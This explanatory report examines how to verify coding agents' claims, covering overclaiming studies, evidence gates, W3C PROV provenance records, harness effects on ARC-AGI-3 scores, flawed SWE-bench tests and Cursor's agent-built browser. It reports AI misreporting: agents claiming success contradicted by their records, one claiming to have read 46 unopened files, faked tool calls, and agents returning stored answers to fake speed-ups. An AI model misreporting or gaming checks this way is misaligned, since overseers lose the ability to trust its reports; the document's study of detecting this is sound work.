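| Faulty explanations | 12.4% | An agent blamed missing output on a tool's trial mode, but the user had a trial run that contained the output | Evidence that rules out other causes |
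| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | An agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy", but the health check was for an older version | Whether the evidence belongs to this file and version |

In most of these cases the agent had done real work. The 225 tests did pass, and the health check succeeded. A reviewer who asks only whether the tests ran will approve both reports, so it is more useful to ask whether the evidence is enough to support the specific claim.

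The 69.3% should carry less weight than the 37.24%, because it describes errors that users noticed and agents admitted. A user who tries a fix that doesn't work will see the same error, but a wrong explanation of why something failed might never come up again. Overstated success could therefore make up a smaller share of all false claims than of the ones counted here, although it seems unlikely to be rare.

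Once a user had challenged a claim, resolving it took an average of 4.3 more user messages (median 3) and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time (median 5.57). These times exclude periods when the agent was waiting for the user, so they don't measure the total time the developer lost. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages in these cases, compared with 17.90% in other sessions. Some of that was probably annoyance at broken software, which they would have felt even if the agent's report had been accurate.

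### Overclaiming, lying and failing

Results like these don't establish that an agent lied, although people often describe them that way, because a trace can't show whether the agent believed its statement was false or intended to deceive. Smyth and colleagues instead define an overclaim as a statement contradicted by evidence in the agent's own context. A reviewer can apply that definition without a theory of what goes on inside the model.

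Misleading summaries could plausibly arise without any plan to deceive. If the people or models who grade an agent during training see only a convincing summary, they will reward summaries that look complete and may mark down an honest admission that the work is unfinished. Smyth and colleagues didn't test this, but they note that OpenAI blamed such grading for false claims by an earlier model, o3. OpenAI trained o3's successor, GPT-5, to admit failure on impossible tasks, but the three later GPT-5.6 models still misled the reader in 93.6% of their incomplete runs.

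An agent can also do a task fairly well and still overclaim. In one run of the payments service review, Claude Opus 5 found three of the four defects but claimed to have read 46 files it never opened.

The opposite combination, poor work with an accurate report, is common in *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark by Wang, Qian and colleagues in which coding agents build or improve other agents. The agents that the coding agents built from scratch averaged only 11.2 out of 100 on unseen cases, yet the records contradicted just 6 of the 42 final reports on that work. Wang and colleagues didn't count failures on unseen cases against a report about the practice cases, so a coding agent's report on its own testing could count as accurate even when the agent it built barely worked.

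They checked 61 final reports, including 19 on attempts to improve an existing agent. In 40, the agent claimed to have finished the task, and the records contradicted nine of these claims. In one of the nine, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output on both practice cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. In the other 21 reports, the agent admitted that it had finished only part of the task or had failed, and the records contradicted none of these.

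It makes sense, then, to spend more time checking claims of success, but 21 reports is a small sample. If 13% of such reports were false, a sample of this size would still contain no false ones about one time in twenty. An agent that claims less is also less likely to be contradicted by the records, but if it withdraws a true claim, the reader doesn't learn of real progress. Yang and colleagues warn that rewarding agents merely for avoiding false claims would favour omission, and they propose testing agents' reports against over-hedged versions as well as overstated ones.

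### Automating the check

Checking every claim by hand takes a long time, so Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and their categories of false claim to compare a report with the records that preceded it. They tested it on 2,356 claims from 409 of the sampled reports. It caught 86.98% of the claims that the annotators had marked unfaithful, and 90.93% of its flags were correct. The same model with a one-sentence request to find unfaithful claims caught 59.71%, and 78.75% of its flags were correct. FaithDetector's macro-F1, which combines both kinds of error across faithful and unfaithful claims, was 93.06%, compared with 80.42% for the one-sentence request.

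That is good enough to direct a reviewer's attention, but the detector still misses about one unfaithful claim in eight. Yang and colleagues caution that their labels may share errors with the detector. The simpler version lacked more than the categories, so the experiment doesn't show how much the categories helped.

A stricter approach is to block any claim without evidence. Chen (2025), in *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)*, put two gates around an agent that runs machine-learning experiments. Before the work starts, one gate checks that the task specifies what evidence would count as success. Afterwards, the other checks in MLflow, a tool that records experiments, that the run exists, finished and has the required files.

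Chen tried this on eight tasks. An agent prompted to reflect on and criticise its own work claimed success on all eight, but the check confirmed none. With only the later gate, two of the eight failed verification. With both gates, seven passed and the system blocked the other before it ran because its criteria were malformed, so there were no false claims.

The drop from eight to zero is less impressive than it sounds. The agent without gates didn't have to log its runs in MLflow, so a missing record doesn't prove that it did no work. Some of those eight claims might be unresolved rather than contradicted under the three verdicts above. The same kind of check served as both the gate and the measure of success, so a system that let through only claims that passed the check was bound to score well.

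Gates and detectors also depend on records the agent can't forge. Chen argues that nobody can fake a run identifier without logging a run, but an agent with permission to log could still record a run that did nothing useful. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. The harness should therefore write the trace somewhere the agent can't edit.

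Even with accurate records, a gate checks only what its criteria specify. In the kernel project, it could confirm that the emulator comparison finished and produced a results file. Unless the team also required that file to show 40 matches, the gate would accept the claim that all 40 kernels match the reference even if some did not.

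## Recording who and what did the work

A provenance record also has to cover events that the trace may not contain, such as an engineer fixing a kernel in her own editor or a colleague emailing her the idea for the fix.

### A disclosure to copy

*Agentic Kernel Optimization* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports what people and coding agents each did in a GPU kernel project. The agents, all running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 inside a framework called Houmao, planned, wrote, profiled and merged three kernels for parts of large language models. People defined the workflow, enforced rules on correctness and cheating, supplied key references, and redirected the search when it stalled, but they did not review or edit the kernel code. The paper also lists the reference notes and tools that the agents received, with their sources.

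A manager could plan from this. Another team might manage without an expert kernel programmer, but it would need somebody who can tell when the agents are stuck. A few additions would make the disclosure better still:

- Luo and colleagues describe their interventions by type, such as pushing agents past small tweaks or pointing out a missed reference. They credit this help with "substantially better performance", so a dated list would help readers judge how much of the speed-up followed from it.
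- One of the tools called OpenAI's Codex to review kernels and suggest other designs. A second company's model therefore contributed ideas, and its version belongs in the record too.
- The paper calls one part of a kernel "hand-written", although its title promises kernels "without hand-written CUDA" (CUDA is Nvidia's system for programming GPUs). The phrase probably means that an agent wrote that part from scratch and didn't take it from a library. Naming the author would remove the doubt.
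- Early on, agents reported speed-ups above 1,000-fold by returning stored answers, and the team responded by adding rules to every agent's prompt. The time of that change matters because earlier and later runs followed different rules.

A full record for the invented kernel project would have these parts:

| Part of the record | What to write down | In the kernel project |
|---|---|---|
| People | What each person decided, wrote or rewrote | The engineer rewrote 4 kernels |
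| Agents | Role and exact model version | One planner and three coders |
| Harness | Version, prompts, tools and memory settings | A new entry whenever a setting changes |
| Outside material | Code, documents and earlier findings, with source and date | The trusted reference, and any library code the agents copied |
| Interventions | Time, person, reason and change | "15:10, engineer, kernel 17 failed its comparison, rewrote it" |

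### One kernel in the W3C model

Plain notes become hard to search once 40 kernels have several versions each. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, published a general model for such records in W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013). It has three basic types:

- An **entity** is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file. As W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) explains, each revision of a document is a new entity.
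- An **activity** takes place over a period of time and uses, changes or produces entities. Writing a kernel is one activity and testing it is another.
- An **agent** bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity. People, organisations and running software can all be agents, so in PROV the engineer is an agent too.

Suppose that the second coding agent wrote kernel 17, the kernel failed the emulator comparison, and the engineer then rewrote it. In PROV-N, W3C's notation for human readers, the core of the record looks like this:

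```
entity(ex:k17v1, [ prov:type="kernel source" ])
entity(ex:k17v2, [ prov:type="kernel source" ])
entity(ex:reference, [ ex:source="supplied by engineer" ])
entity(ex:harness, [ ex:version="2.1" ])
entity(ex:task17, [ prov:type='prov:Plan' ])
entity(ex:result1, [ ex:verdict="mismatch" ])
entity(ex:result2, [ ex:verdict="match" ])

agent(ex:engineer, [ prov:type='prov:Person' ])
agent(ex:planner, [ prov:type='prov:SoftwareAgent', ex:model="A-1" ])
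agent(ex:coder2, [ prov:type='prov:SoftwareAgent', ex:model="B-3" ])

activity(ex:write, 2026-09-14T10:02:00, 2026-09-14T10:31:00)
wasAssociatedWith(ex:write, ex:coder2, ex:task17, [ prov:role="author" ])
actedOnBehalfOf(ex:coder2, ex:planner, ex:write)
actedOnBehalfOf(ex:planner, ex:engineer, ex:write)
used(ex:write, ex:harness, -)
wasGeneratedBy(ex:k17v1, ex:write, -)

activity(ex:test1)
used(ex:test1, ex:k17v1, -)
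used(ex:test1, ex:reference, -)
wasGeneratedBy(ex:result1, ex:test1, -)

activity(ex:rewrite, 2026-09-14T15:10:00, 2026-09-14T15:52:00)
wasAssociatedWith(ex:rewrite, ex:engineer, -, [ prov:role="author" ])
used(ex:rewrite, ex:k17v1, -)
wasGeneratedBy(ex:k17v2, ex:rewrite, -)
wasDerivedFrom(ex:k17v2, ex:k17v1, [ prov:type='prov:Revision' ])

activity(ex:test2)
used(ex:test2, ex:k17v2, -)
used(ex:test2, ex:reference, -)
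wasGeneratedBy(ex:result2, ex:test2, -)
```

The two versions of the kernel are separate entities with different authors, and the match is linked only to the second. A program can start from the match and follow the links back to the engineer's rewrite, then to the coding agent's first attempt. A hyphen marks an optional detail that the writer left out.

PROV is a general model and has no ready-made fields for a language model or a harness. The team chose the labels that start with "ex:", and another team might choose different ones. Two groups that want to compare records have to agree on these labels first.

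The record also needs a named author. PROV lets a writer group statements into a named "bundle" and record who made the bundle and when. A reader can then see whether the harness produced the record automatically or a coding agent wrote it about itself. If the agent wrote it, the record deserves no more trust than the agent's closing message.

### How the record changes the count

With such a record for every kernel, the team can sort the results by who wrote the final version:

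| Final version | Matches the reference | Doesn't match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' own code | 32 | 4 | 36 |
| Engineer's rewrite | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 36 | 4 | 40 |

The project delivered 36 matching kernels out of 40 (90%). The agents themselves produced 32 matching kernels out of 40 (80%). The denominator stays at 40 because the agents attempted all of them. Excluding the four rewritten kernels would remove half of the agents' failures and overstate their success rate.

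A manager who plans from the final count of 90% would expect 4 kernels in a batch of 40 to need a person's attention. The agents left 8 in that state, so with a difference of ten percentage points, the plan would allow for only half the repair work.

Calling the 32 kernels "unaided" also requires a record of hints, because the file history would show an agent as sole author even if the engineer had told it which loop to change. The time of each rewrite matters too, because if she stepped in after one failed attempt, the agents might have solved some of the four by themselves with more tries, and 32 would understate what they can do.

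### One model, two harnesses

A dispute over OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra involved two scores for the same model run in different harnesses. The benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, is a set of turn-based puzzle games in which an agent must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, published both scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, on the same day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

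The lower score comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The model carries forward only the notes it selects. The higher score comes from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses memory features OpenAI designed. It preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation so the model can continue.

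| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

Astra's two headline scores were 62.7% at maximum effort with one harness and 99.9% at high effort with the other. At equal effort, the gap between the harnesses was at least 35.9 points. A record that gave only the model's name would not show this difference, which is larger than many gaps between rival models.

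OpenAI had made its case in July, when it was puzzled by the low scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters. Sol therefore had to work out the game again at each move. Enabling the two settings raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI argues that a test with both settings is closer to real use, because it trains its models with retained reasoning and uses both settings in its products.

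ARC Prize wants a like-for-like comparison between companies and believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games through the plain interface. It also can't see the reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves. It now publishes the scores from both the plain interface and the Provider Adapter, with labels.

I think both sides have a reasonable case, because they are answering different questions. The higher score is more useful to a customer who will use OpenAI's memory features, and the lower one to someone comparing companies. However, an identical interface can still disadvantage a model whose training relied on features the interface lacks.

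Readers were misled when the scores circulated without the harness. In OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, the sentence that gives the 99.9% score doesn't name the harness. News coverage then compared that score with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's own launch story made this comparison. The gap between the two models is 54.9 points on the Standard harness, but the mixed comparison inflates it to 92.1.

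TNW's headline goes too far in the other direction. Sol had similar memory features in OpenAI's July experiment but scored only 38.3%. That experiment used the public games and OpenAI's version of the harness, so the comparison is rough. Even so, the model evidently accounts for a good part of Astra's score.

ARC Prize's summary makes the same omission. It reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, but only the body of the article explains that this result came from the Provider Adapter. In a third harness, where Astra could run code, it wrote its own maze solvers and planners. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools. A provenance record should list such tools even though no person supplied them.

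### Four years of earlier findings

The information people give an agent can matter as much as its harness. In September 2026, Anthropic credited Claude with helping to discover an enzyme system. That same month, The New York Times reported that a group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude.

Both accounts could be true. "Helping" allows for other contributors, and the group's earlier work doesn't rule out that Claude added something. To judge the size of Claude's part, a reader would need to compare the announced discovery with a dated copy of the findings the group supplied. If the discovery was already in those findings, Claude restated it, but if an important step first appeared in Claude's output, Claude has a fair claim to that step, unless a person suggested it elsewhere or Claude had encountered it in training.

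A log that began with the first prompt would leave out the four years before it. A report based on that log could be accurate about everything in the session and still give the model too much credit. Earlier findings therefore need their own entry, with a source and a date, as outside code does.

But even that entry wouldn't show whether the findings influenced the result. W3C distinguishes using something from deriving something from it, giving the example of a painter who mixes a paint but never applies it to the canvas. Under PROV, the writer of the record decides whether one thing derived from another. A log showing that Claude had the Copenhagen findings can't by itself establish that Claude would have failed without them.

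Rerunning the model several times without the findings would provide some evidence, though not conclusive evidence, if it also had no access to the published discovery. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, point out that a model may make different choices when someone repeats the same steps. They also argue that PROV records and action logs show what a system ran but not which evidence supports each of its claims. They want research agents to store links between each key claim and the evidence that supports or contradicts it.

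### What a complete log leaves open

Imteyaz, Rifat and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Nobody Did This*, a proposal for a workshop at an October 2026 conference. They argue that people can attribute a contribution because colleagues saw someone make it and could challenge it or ask that person to defend it. When someone develops an idea in conversation with a model, there may never have been a clear boundary between the person's part and the model's. In that case a log can't record who contributed what, because that information never existed.

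In research by Zindulka and colleagues, workers often forgot the source of content, especially when a workflow mixed human and AI steps. Another concern is agents that tidy a team's notes before anyone else reads them. Such an edit can restructure the argument and shift credit for its main ideas while looking like a change of wording.

The workshop includes an exercise. Groups receive a final report, its drafts and a log of every agent interaction, and then try to answer four questions. The organisers predict that the log will offer no definitive answer to any of them. They are building the materials themselves and have no results yet, so this is an expectation. It also seems too pessimistic for some of the questions:

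- **Who had the original idea for the central framing?** The log can show where the idea first appeared in writing. It may have come from a conversation that nobody recorded.
- **Whose position won when two collaborators disagreed?** If both wrote down their positions before the agent combined them, a reader can often tell by comparing the texts.
- **Which contributions survived the agent's rewriting?** Comparing the drafts before and after answers much of this too.
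- **Who should be accountable if the central claim is wrong?** A list of events can't settle this, because the answer depends on what people agreed or what their institution requires.

W3C's PROV model has the same limit on accountability. In its example, a student acts for a supervisor, who acts for a department chair, who acts for a university. PROV can record that chain, but it doesn't specify how much responsibility each party bears.

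Imteyaz and colleagues accept that documentation works when human and agent contributions can still be told apart, as when an agent checks grammar. Most of the kernel project is like this, since a file history can show who rewrote kernel 17. It would be much harder to establish who came up with an algorithm that the engineer and an agent worked out together over twenty messages.

### Recording contributions during the work

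Some of this information is lost only because nobody records it in time. *Clarus* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform for shared research projects that records contributions as the work proceeds, whether they come from AI systems, people or whole laboratories. The paper appeared about a month before the workshop proposal and addresses part of the same problem.

Clarus records a provisional split of credit before each phase of a project and another once it has assigned the tasks. It settles the final split after an audit. In outline:

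provisional credit = *f*(participants' declarations, tasks)

final credit = *g*(provisional credit, audit results, files produced, provenance, evidence)

The project chooses the rules *f* and *g*, such as a vote among participants or a decision by an arbitrator, so the same evidence can lead to different shares of credit. Readers need to know which rules produced the final split.

Guo and colleagues report one case, in which eight agents produced a research paper about a new benchmark. The run had 30 tasks and left 19 credit records and 589 trace events. Nearly a third of the events (181) concerned credit. The order of authors on the agents' paper followed the final credit.

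During the experiments, an auditing agent gave one task a score of zero because of problems with the origin of some software and too little evidence. This led the system to redesign that phase. It logged the decision as a human checkpoint, but the change had been accepted automatically because someone had switched on automatic approval before the project started. Anyone who saw only the label would assume that a person had considered the decision. An entry for a human intervention should therefore record who acted and when.

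The case also shows that most of a study's framing can be in place before any agent declares a contribution. The research goal given to Clarus already named the benchmark, its central framework, the five systems to compare and the conference.

Guo and colleagues present the run as an illustration and don't claim that it shows an advantage over other ways of working. They acknowledge that framing, originality and repair work are hard to measure by counting tasks or files, and they want the credit records to support human judgement about authorship. Collusion and fabricated evidence remain unsolved problems.

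Clarus addresses forgetting well, but it addresses Imteyaz and colleagues' main objection less well, because declaring contributions on the day doesn't help a participant who can't tell whose idea something was. A share of credit also doesn't establish who is accountable for a mistake.

The kernel team could get much of the benefit with a much simpler process. Whenever the engineer steps in, she can add one line with the time, the problem, the change and the source of the idea. Before the work starts, the team can also write down which person will be responsible if the kernels turn out to be wrong.

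## Reporting deterministic checks

A compiler gives the same result for the same code whether an engineer or an agent wrote it, so a reader can trust a pass without trusting the author. But a pass shows only that one command, run on one version of the files and on one machine, found no violation of the rule it checks. It doesn't show that the delivered software works, which also depends on what its users need.

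### Four conditions on a pass

A pass supports "it works" only if all of these hold:

- The check ran on the final version. Any later edit leaves the verdict attached to files that nobody is shipping, as with the agent that Yang and colleagues found calling a fix healthy after a check of an older version.
- The agent could not alter the check. An agent that can write to the tests can delete a failing one, loosen the tolerance or replace the reference output. If it can read the expected answers, it can simply return them.
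- The check covers the stated requirement. A login page can accept every correct password in its tests and still accept wrong ones.
- The environment matches the one in the claim. In SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, some tests could fail merely because of the operating system or the version of Python, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

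The kernel project has two checks to take through these conditions:

| Condition | 40 of 40 compile | 36 of 40 match in the emulator |
|---|---|---|
| Final version | Holds if the compiler ran again after the engineer's four rewrites | Holds for kernel 17, whose second version has its own recorded match; the other three rewrites need the same |
| No tampering | Agents can't change the compiler, but they could drop a file from the build or switch off part of a kernel | Holds if the inputs, tolerance and reference are stored where agents can't write, and the agents can't copy the answers |
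| Requirement | Covers only whether the code is valid; an empty kernel also compiles | Covers the inputs that someone tried |
| Environment | Matches, because a compiler can produce instructions for a chip that isn't in the machine | Doesn't match any claim about a physical GPU |

If the team has confirmed the version and ruled out tampering, it can report the compiler's result as "All 40 delivered kernels compile without errors for the named GPU." It can report the comparison as "In the emulator, 36 of the 40 delivered kernels match the reference on the listed inputs, within the stated tolerance, and 4 do not."

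Neither sentence supports the claim "36 kernels work on the GPU". A GPU runs many threads at the same time, but an emulator may run them one after another. A kernel whose threads overwrite each other's results could therefore pass in the emulator and fail on the GPU.

### The fields to report

Readers can apply most of these conditions themselves if the report gives them a few details. In the kernel project, the entries might look like this:

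| Field | Compilation | Emulator comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Command | `make kernels` | `make compare` |
| Version of the work | Commit 7c1e40a, no later edits | Commit 7c1e40a, no later edits |
| Environment | Compiler 12.4, named target GPU | Emulator 3.1 on a CPU, no GPU present |
| Checks run | 40 | 40 |
| Failed | 0 | 4 |
| Skipped | 0 | 0 |
| Who wrote the tests | The compiler's developers | The engineer, who supplied the reference and the inputs |

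A commit is a saved snapshot of a project's files with its own identifier.

Writers tend to leave out skipped tests because many test programs report overall success even when they skip some. If the kernel team had also written ten tests that need a GPU, its machine would probably have skipped all ten and still displayed a pass. The number of tests run also matters, because a command that looked in the wrong folder and found no tests has no failures either.

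Knowing who wrote the tests matters most when an agent did. If one agent misreads the requirement and writes both the kernel and its test, the kernel will pass even though both are wrong. Publishing the tests, as the Agentic Benchmark Checklist requires of benchmarks, gives outsiders a chance to notice the error.

### Faulty tests

Experts can write and review a test and still get it wrong. The best-known example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. An agent receives a bug report and the code from before the fix. The grader then runs hidden tests, all of which the agent has to pass. Some of these tests failed before the original fix and should now pass, while others should pass both before and after. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024 after three engineers had independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks.

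In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, which its o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any flaw they reported. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4%:

- In 35.5%, the tests demand details of implementation that a correct fix doesn't need. The tests for one task from Pylint, a code checker, import a function called `get_annotation`. The bug report never mentions that name, so a correct fix that uses a different one fails.
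- In 18.8%, the tests check for behaviour that the description leaves out. One task from the mathematics library SymPy describes a single bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.
- The other 5.1% had assorted problems.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI chose because a strong model kept failing them, and tests that reject correct work should be most common there. Even if the other 362 tasks are all sound, the 82 flawed ones make up 16.4% of the full 500. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the benchmark independently, had estimated an error rate of 5% to 10%.

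Flaws like these lower some models' scores more than others'. All the leading models that OpenAI probed could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the description for some tasks, so those tasks were evidently in their training data. A model that has memorized the name `get_annotation` can pass a test that a more capable model fails. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and on one of them its reasoning included a required parameter that the task description did not clearly specify.

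OpenAI advised other developers to switch to a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, then audited it too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Investigator agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of the flagged tasks broken (27.4% of all public tasks). In a separate review, software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. Both reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so neither count includes broken tasks that the filter missed.

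OpenAI sells coding models, so it has an interest in how such scores look. But it created the first benchmark and had recommended the second, so both audits count against its own earlier judgement.

The Pro audit also found tests that check so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix passes. The engineers identified this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agent-assisted review. Such tests make the score too high, whereas overly strict tests make it too low by failing correct work. If a benchmark has both, the errors can partly cancel in the total while many of the individual verdicts stay wrong.

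For the same reason, nobody can correct a SWE-bench Pro score by adding 30 points. The best model had scored 80.3% on the public tasks, failing about 144 of them. If at least 200 tasks are broken, that model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Some of those passes may be sound solutions that happened to satisfy a strict test, and others may be incomplete fixes or answers memorized from training.

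The kernel team should therefore look into its 4 failures as well as its 36 passes. A kernel that adds the same numbers in a different order gets a slightly different result because of rounding, and it will fail if the tolerance is too tight.

### Passing the tests and getting merged

A project's maintainers want a patch (a proposed change to the code) to fix the bug, be readable later and not break anything else. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) describes an experiment on how often patches that pass the tests meet that standard.

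METR recruited four active maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects: scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches for up to 95 tasks, without being told whether a person or a model had written each one. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. For each patch, the maintainers either accepted it or requested changes and gave their main reason. METR counted any patch that failed the automated tests as rejected.

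Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%.

After this adjustment, the models' scores averaged 24.2 percentage points lower than under the automated tests (standard error 2.7). Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. METR says maintainers would not merge roughly half of the passing patches even after the adjustment, but the averages behind its two gaps imply a figure closer to 40%.

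METR's margins of error leave out the uncertainty in the baseline. With only 47 human patches, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%. Putting those values into METR's averages gives a gap of about 16 to 30 points, so it is much more certain that a gap exists than how large it is.

Some maintainers rejected patches for code quality, such as verbose code or a style that didn't follow the project's standards, which doesn't contradict a claim that the patch works. Others found that the patch broke other code or didn't fix the reported bug, faults that the tests had missed. A report therefore needs a review to claim that a patch is "ready to merge", but can rely on the tests if it claims only that the patch "passes the project's tests".

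The agents had only one attempt, which was unfair to them because human developers normally revise their work after a review. But METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favored the agents. The maintainers also worked without their usual continuous integration (CI), the automated checks that a project runs on each change. METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches, and newer models may do better.

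METR also had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks. They found that the tests had wrongly rejected a patch in only one of the 27 tasks. That share is far below OpenAI's 59.4%, but the samples differ. Most failures by an ordinary model are probably real failures, while OpenAI looked at tasks that a strong model had failed repeatedly. METR's 27 tasks also came from a pilot and a later check and were not a random sample.

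### Cursor's browser

In January 2026, a dispute over an AI-built web browser was almost entirely about checks that its developer, the AI code editor company Cursor, could have reported but didn't. Cursor announced on 14 January that hundreds of agents had spent close to a week "building a web browser from scratch". In its blog post, it reported over a million lines of code and linked to the files.

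Chief executive Michael Truell went further in a post on X. He described more than three million lines of code, a "from-scratch" rendering engine (the part that turns a page's code into an image) and "a custom JS VM" (a program that runs the JavaScript in web pages). He also wrote that the agents had worked for a week without human intervention. The post had over 6 million views by the time Goldman (2026) published *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*. The Hans India's *AI Builds a Web Browser in a Week* quotes his caveats that the browser "kind of works" and was "very very far from production software". Other coverage was less careful. The Decoder used the phrase "a working browser" in the headline of *Cursor's agent swarm tackles one of software's hardest problems*.

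Two days after Cursor announced its browser experiment, the pseudonymous developer embedding-shapes tried to compile the code and got 34 errors. The developer then checked 100 earlier commits and found none that compiled cleanly (*Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, 2026). The project's own CI was failing, and Cursor had not named a version that was known to build. embedding-shapes conceded that Cursor's blog post never explicitly claimed the browser worked.

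Other critics looked at where the code came from. On Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, nindalf pointed to three outside libraries in the project's list of dependencies. Two, for reading HTML and CSS, come from the existing browser engine Servo, and the third connects to an existing JavaScript engine. nindalf concluded that the browser was just Servo "with extra steps".

That went too far, because a list of libraries doesn't show how much of each one a program uses. Wilson Lin, the engineer who ran the project, replied on the forum as wilsonzlin that agents were writing the JavaScript engine, the text and painting systems, and several kinds of page layout. He accepted that the agents could have written some of the imported parts themselves, and suggested that "from scratch" might reasonably allow any library that other major browsers also use. That definition is defensible, but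 readers of the announcement had no way of knowing it.

Lin also merged a newer snapshot that fixed the build, and the project gained build instructions. On 19 January the independent programmer Simon Willison followed them on a Mac and got a working browser window. He found that it rendered Google's homepage and his own site legibly and mostly correctly, with obvious faults such as badly styled buttons (Willison, 2026, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*).

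Lin then demonstrated the browser in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, an interview with Willison (2026). It loaded pages from GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN, all usable but a little slow. JavaScript was off because the agents were still building the engine and had put it behind a setting. Lin also explained that so many versions hadn't compiled because the harness allowed small errors, which other agents soon fixed. Requiring every commit to build would have slowed down thousands of agents.

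This was a sensible choice for an experiment in coordination, but it meant that naming a commit that builds was essential. *Cursor is using AI to build the next Cursor* (Buntz, 2026) quotes Lin describing the output as "like 99% compilable", but one remaining error can stop a build.

Each claim had a check that would have settled it, or come close:

| Claim | Check | What people found |
|---|---|---|
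| The browser exists as a program that runs | Build a named commit on a clean machine with a published command | Failed on 16 January, succeeded on 19 January with newer code |
| It displays web pages | Load a fixed list of pages and compare them with an established browser | The few pages tried were mostly correct, with visible faults |
| It is "from scratch" | Define the term, then list the libraries that the running program calls | Agents wrote several major parts, but imported code handled others, including some page layout |
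| It has a custom JavaScript engine | Open a page whose script changes what appears on screen | The code existed, but the demonstrated browser had JavaScript switched off |
| It has over three million lines | Count the lines without third-party code, test files and generated documents | The count of 3.16 million included all of these |
| It ran for a week without human help | Inspect the harness's records of prompts and edits | Lin described the runs as autonomous, but nobody outside Cursor reported checking the records |

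Even a correct line count is a poor guide to success. Later, embedding-shapes directed one agent to build another browser in three days. The browser had 20,000 lines and used no outside Rust libraries, although it relied on the operating system to draw images and text. Willison downloaded the released program and ran it (*One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, 2026).

Cursor used a stronger test for its next big project. Lin (2026), in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, wrote that the browser had "succeeded as a proof of concept, but fell far short of polished software". The company then had agents rebuild the database program SQLite from its documentation, and scored the result on a held-out test suite. An improved group of agents using the model Grok 4.5 passed 80% of the tests in four hours.

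## Reporting the judgements of models

Tests cannot show whether the next engineer will understand a kernel. In the kernel project, the team used a model to judge such questions, and it rated 30 of the 40 kernels ready for use. How many kernels the model rated ready is a fact, but their readiness is only the model's opinion.

When somebody shortens a report, the fact that "the judge rated 30 kernels ready" easily turns into the judge's opinion that "30 kernels are ready". The safest wording keeps the judge as the subject of the sentence wherever the number appears, including in the summary.

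The team can also compare the verdicts with the emulator results. Since 36 kernels match the reference, the judge must have rejected at least six whose output was correct. Those rejections may be justified, for example if the code was unreadable. But if the judge approved any of the four kernels that don't match, that is a mistake the team should report.

### The case for judges, and their biases

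*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) attributes the appeal of judges to their scale, adaptability and low cost. A judge can read all 40 kernels quickly and apply criteria that nobody has managed to turn into a test. FaithDetector, which is also a judge, caught 87% of the unfaithful claims in coding agents' reports.

A judge can also recognise good work that an overly strict test rejects. In AgentRewardBench, a collection of web-agent runs with expert labels, rule-based checks underestimated how often agents had succeeded, but Li (2026) points out in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* that the judges overestimated it.

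Li also lists biases that earlier research found. A judge may favour an answer because of its position in the prompt, because it is long, or because the judge wrote it. Judges also favour text with low perplexity, meaning wording that a language model can easily predict, and they can fail to recognise objectively wrong answers.

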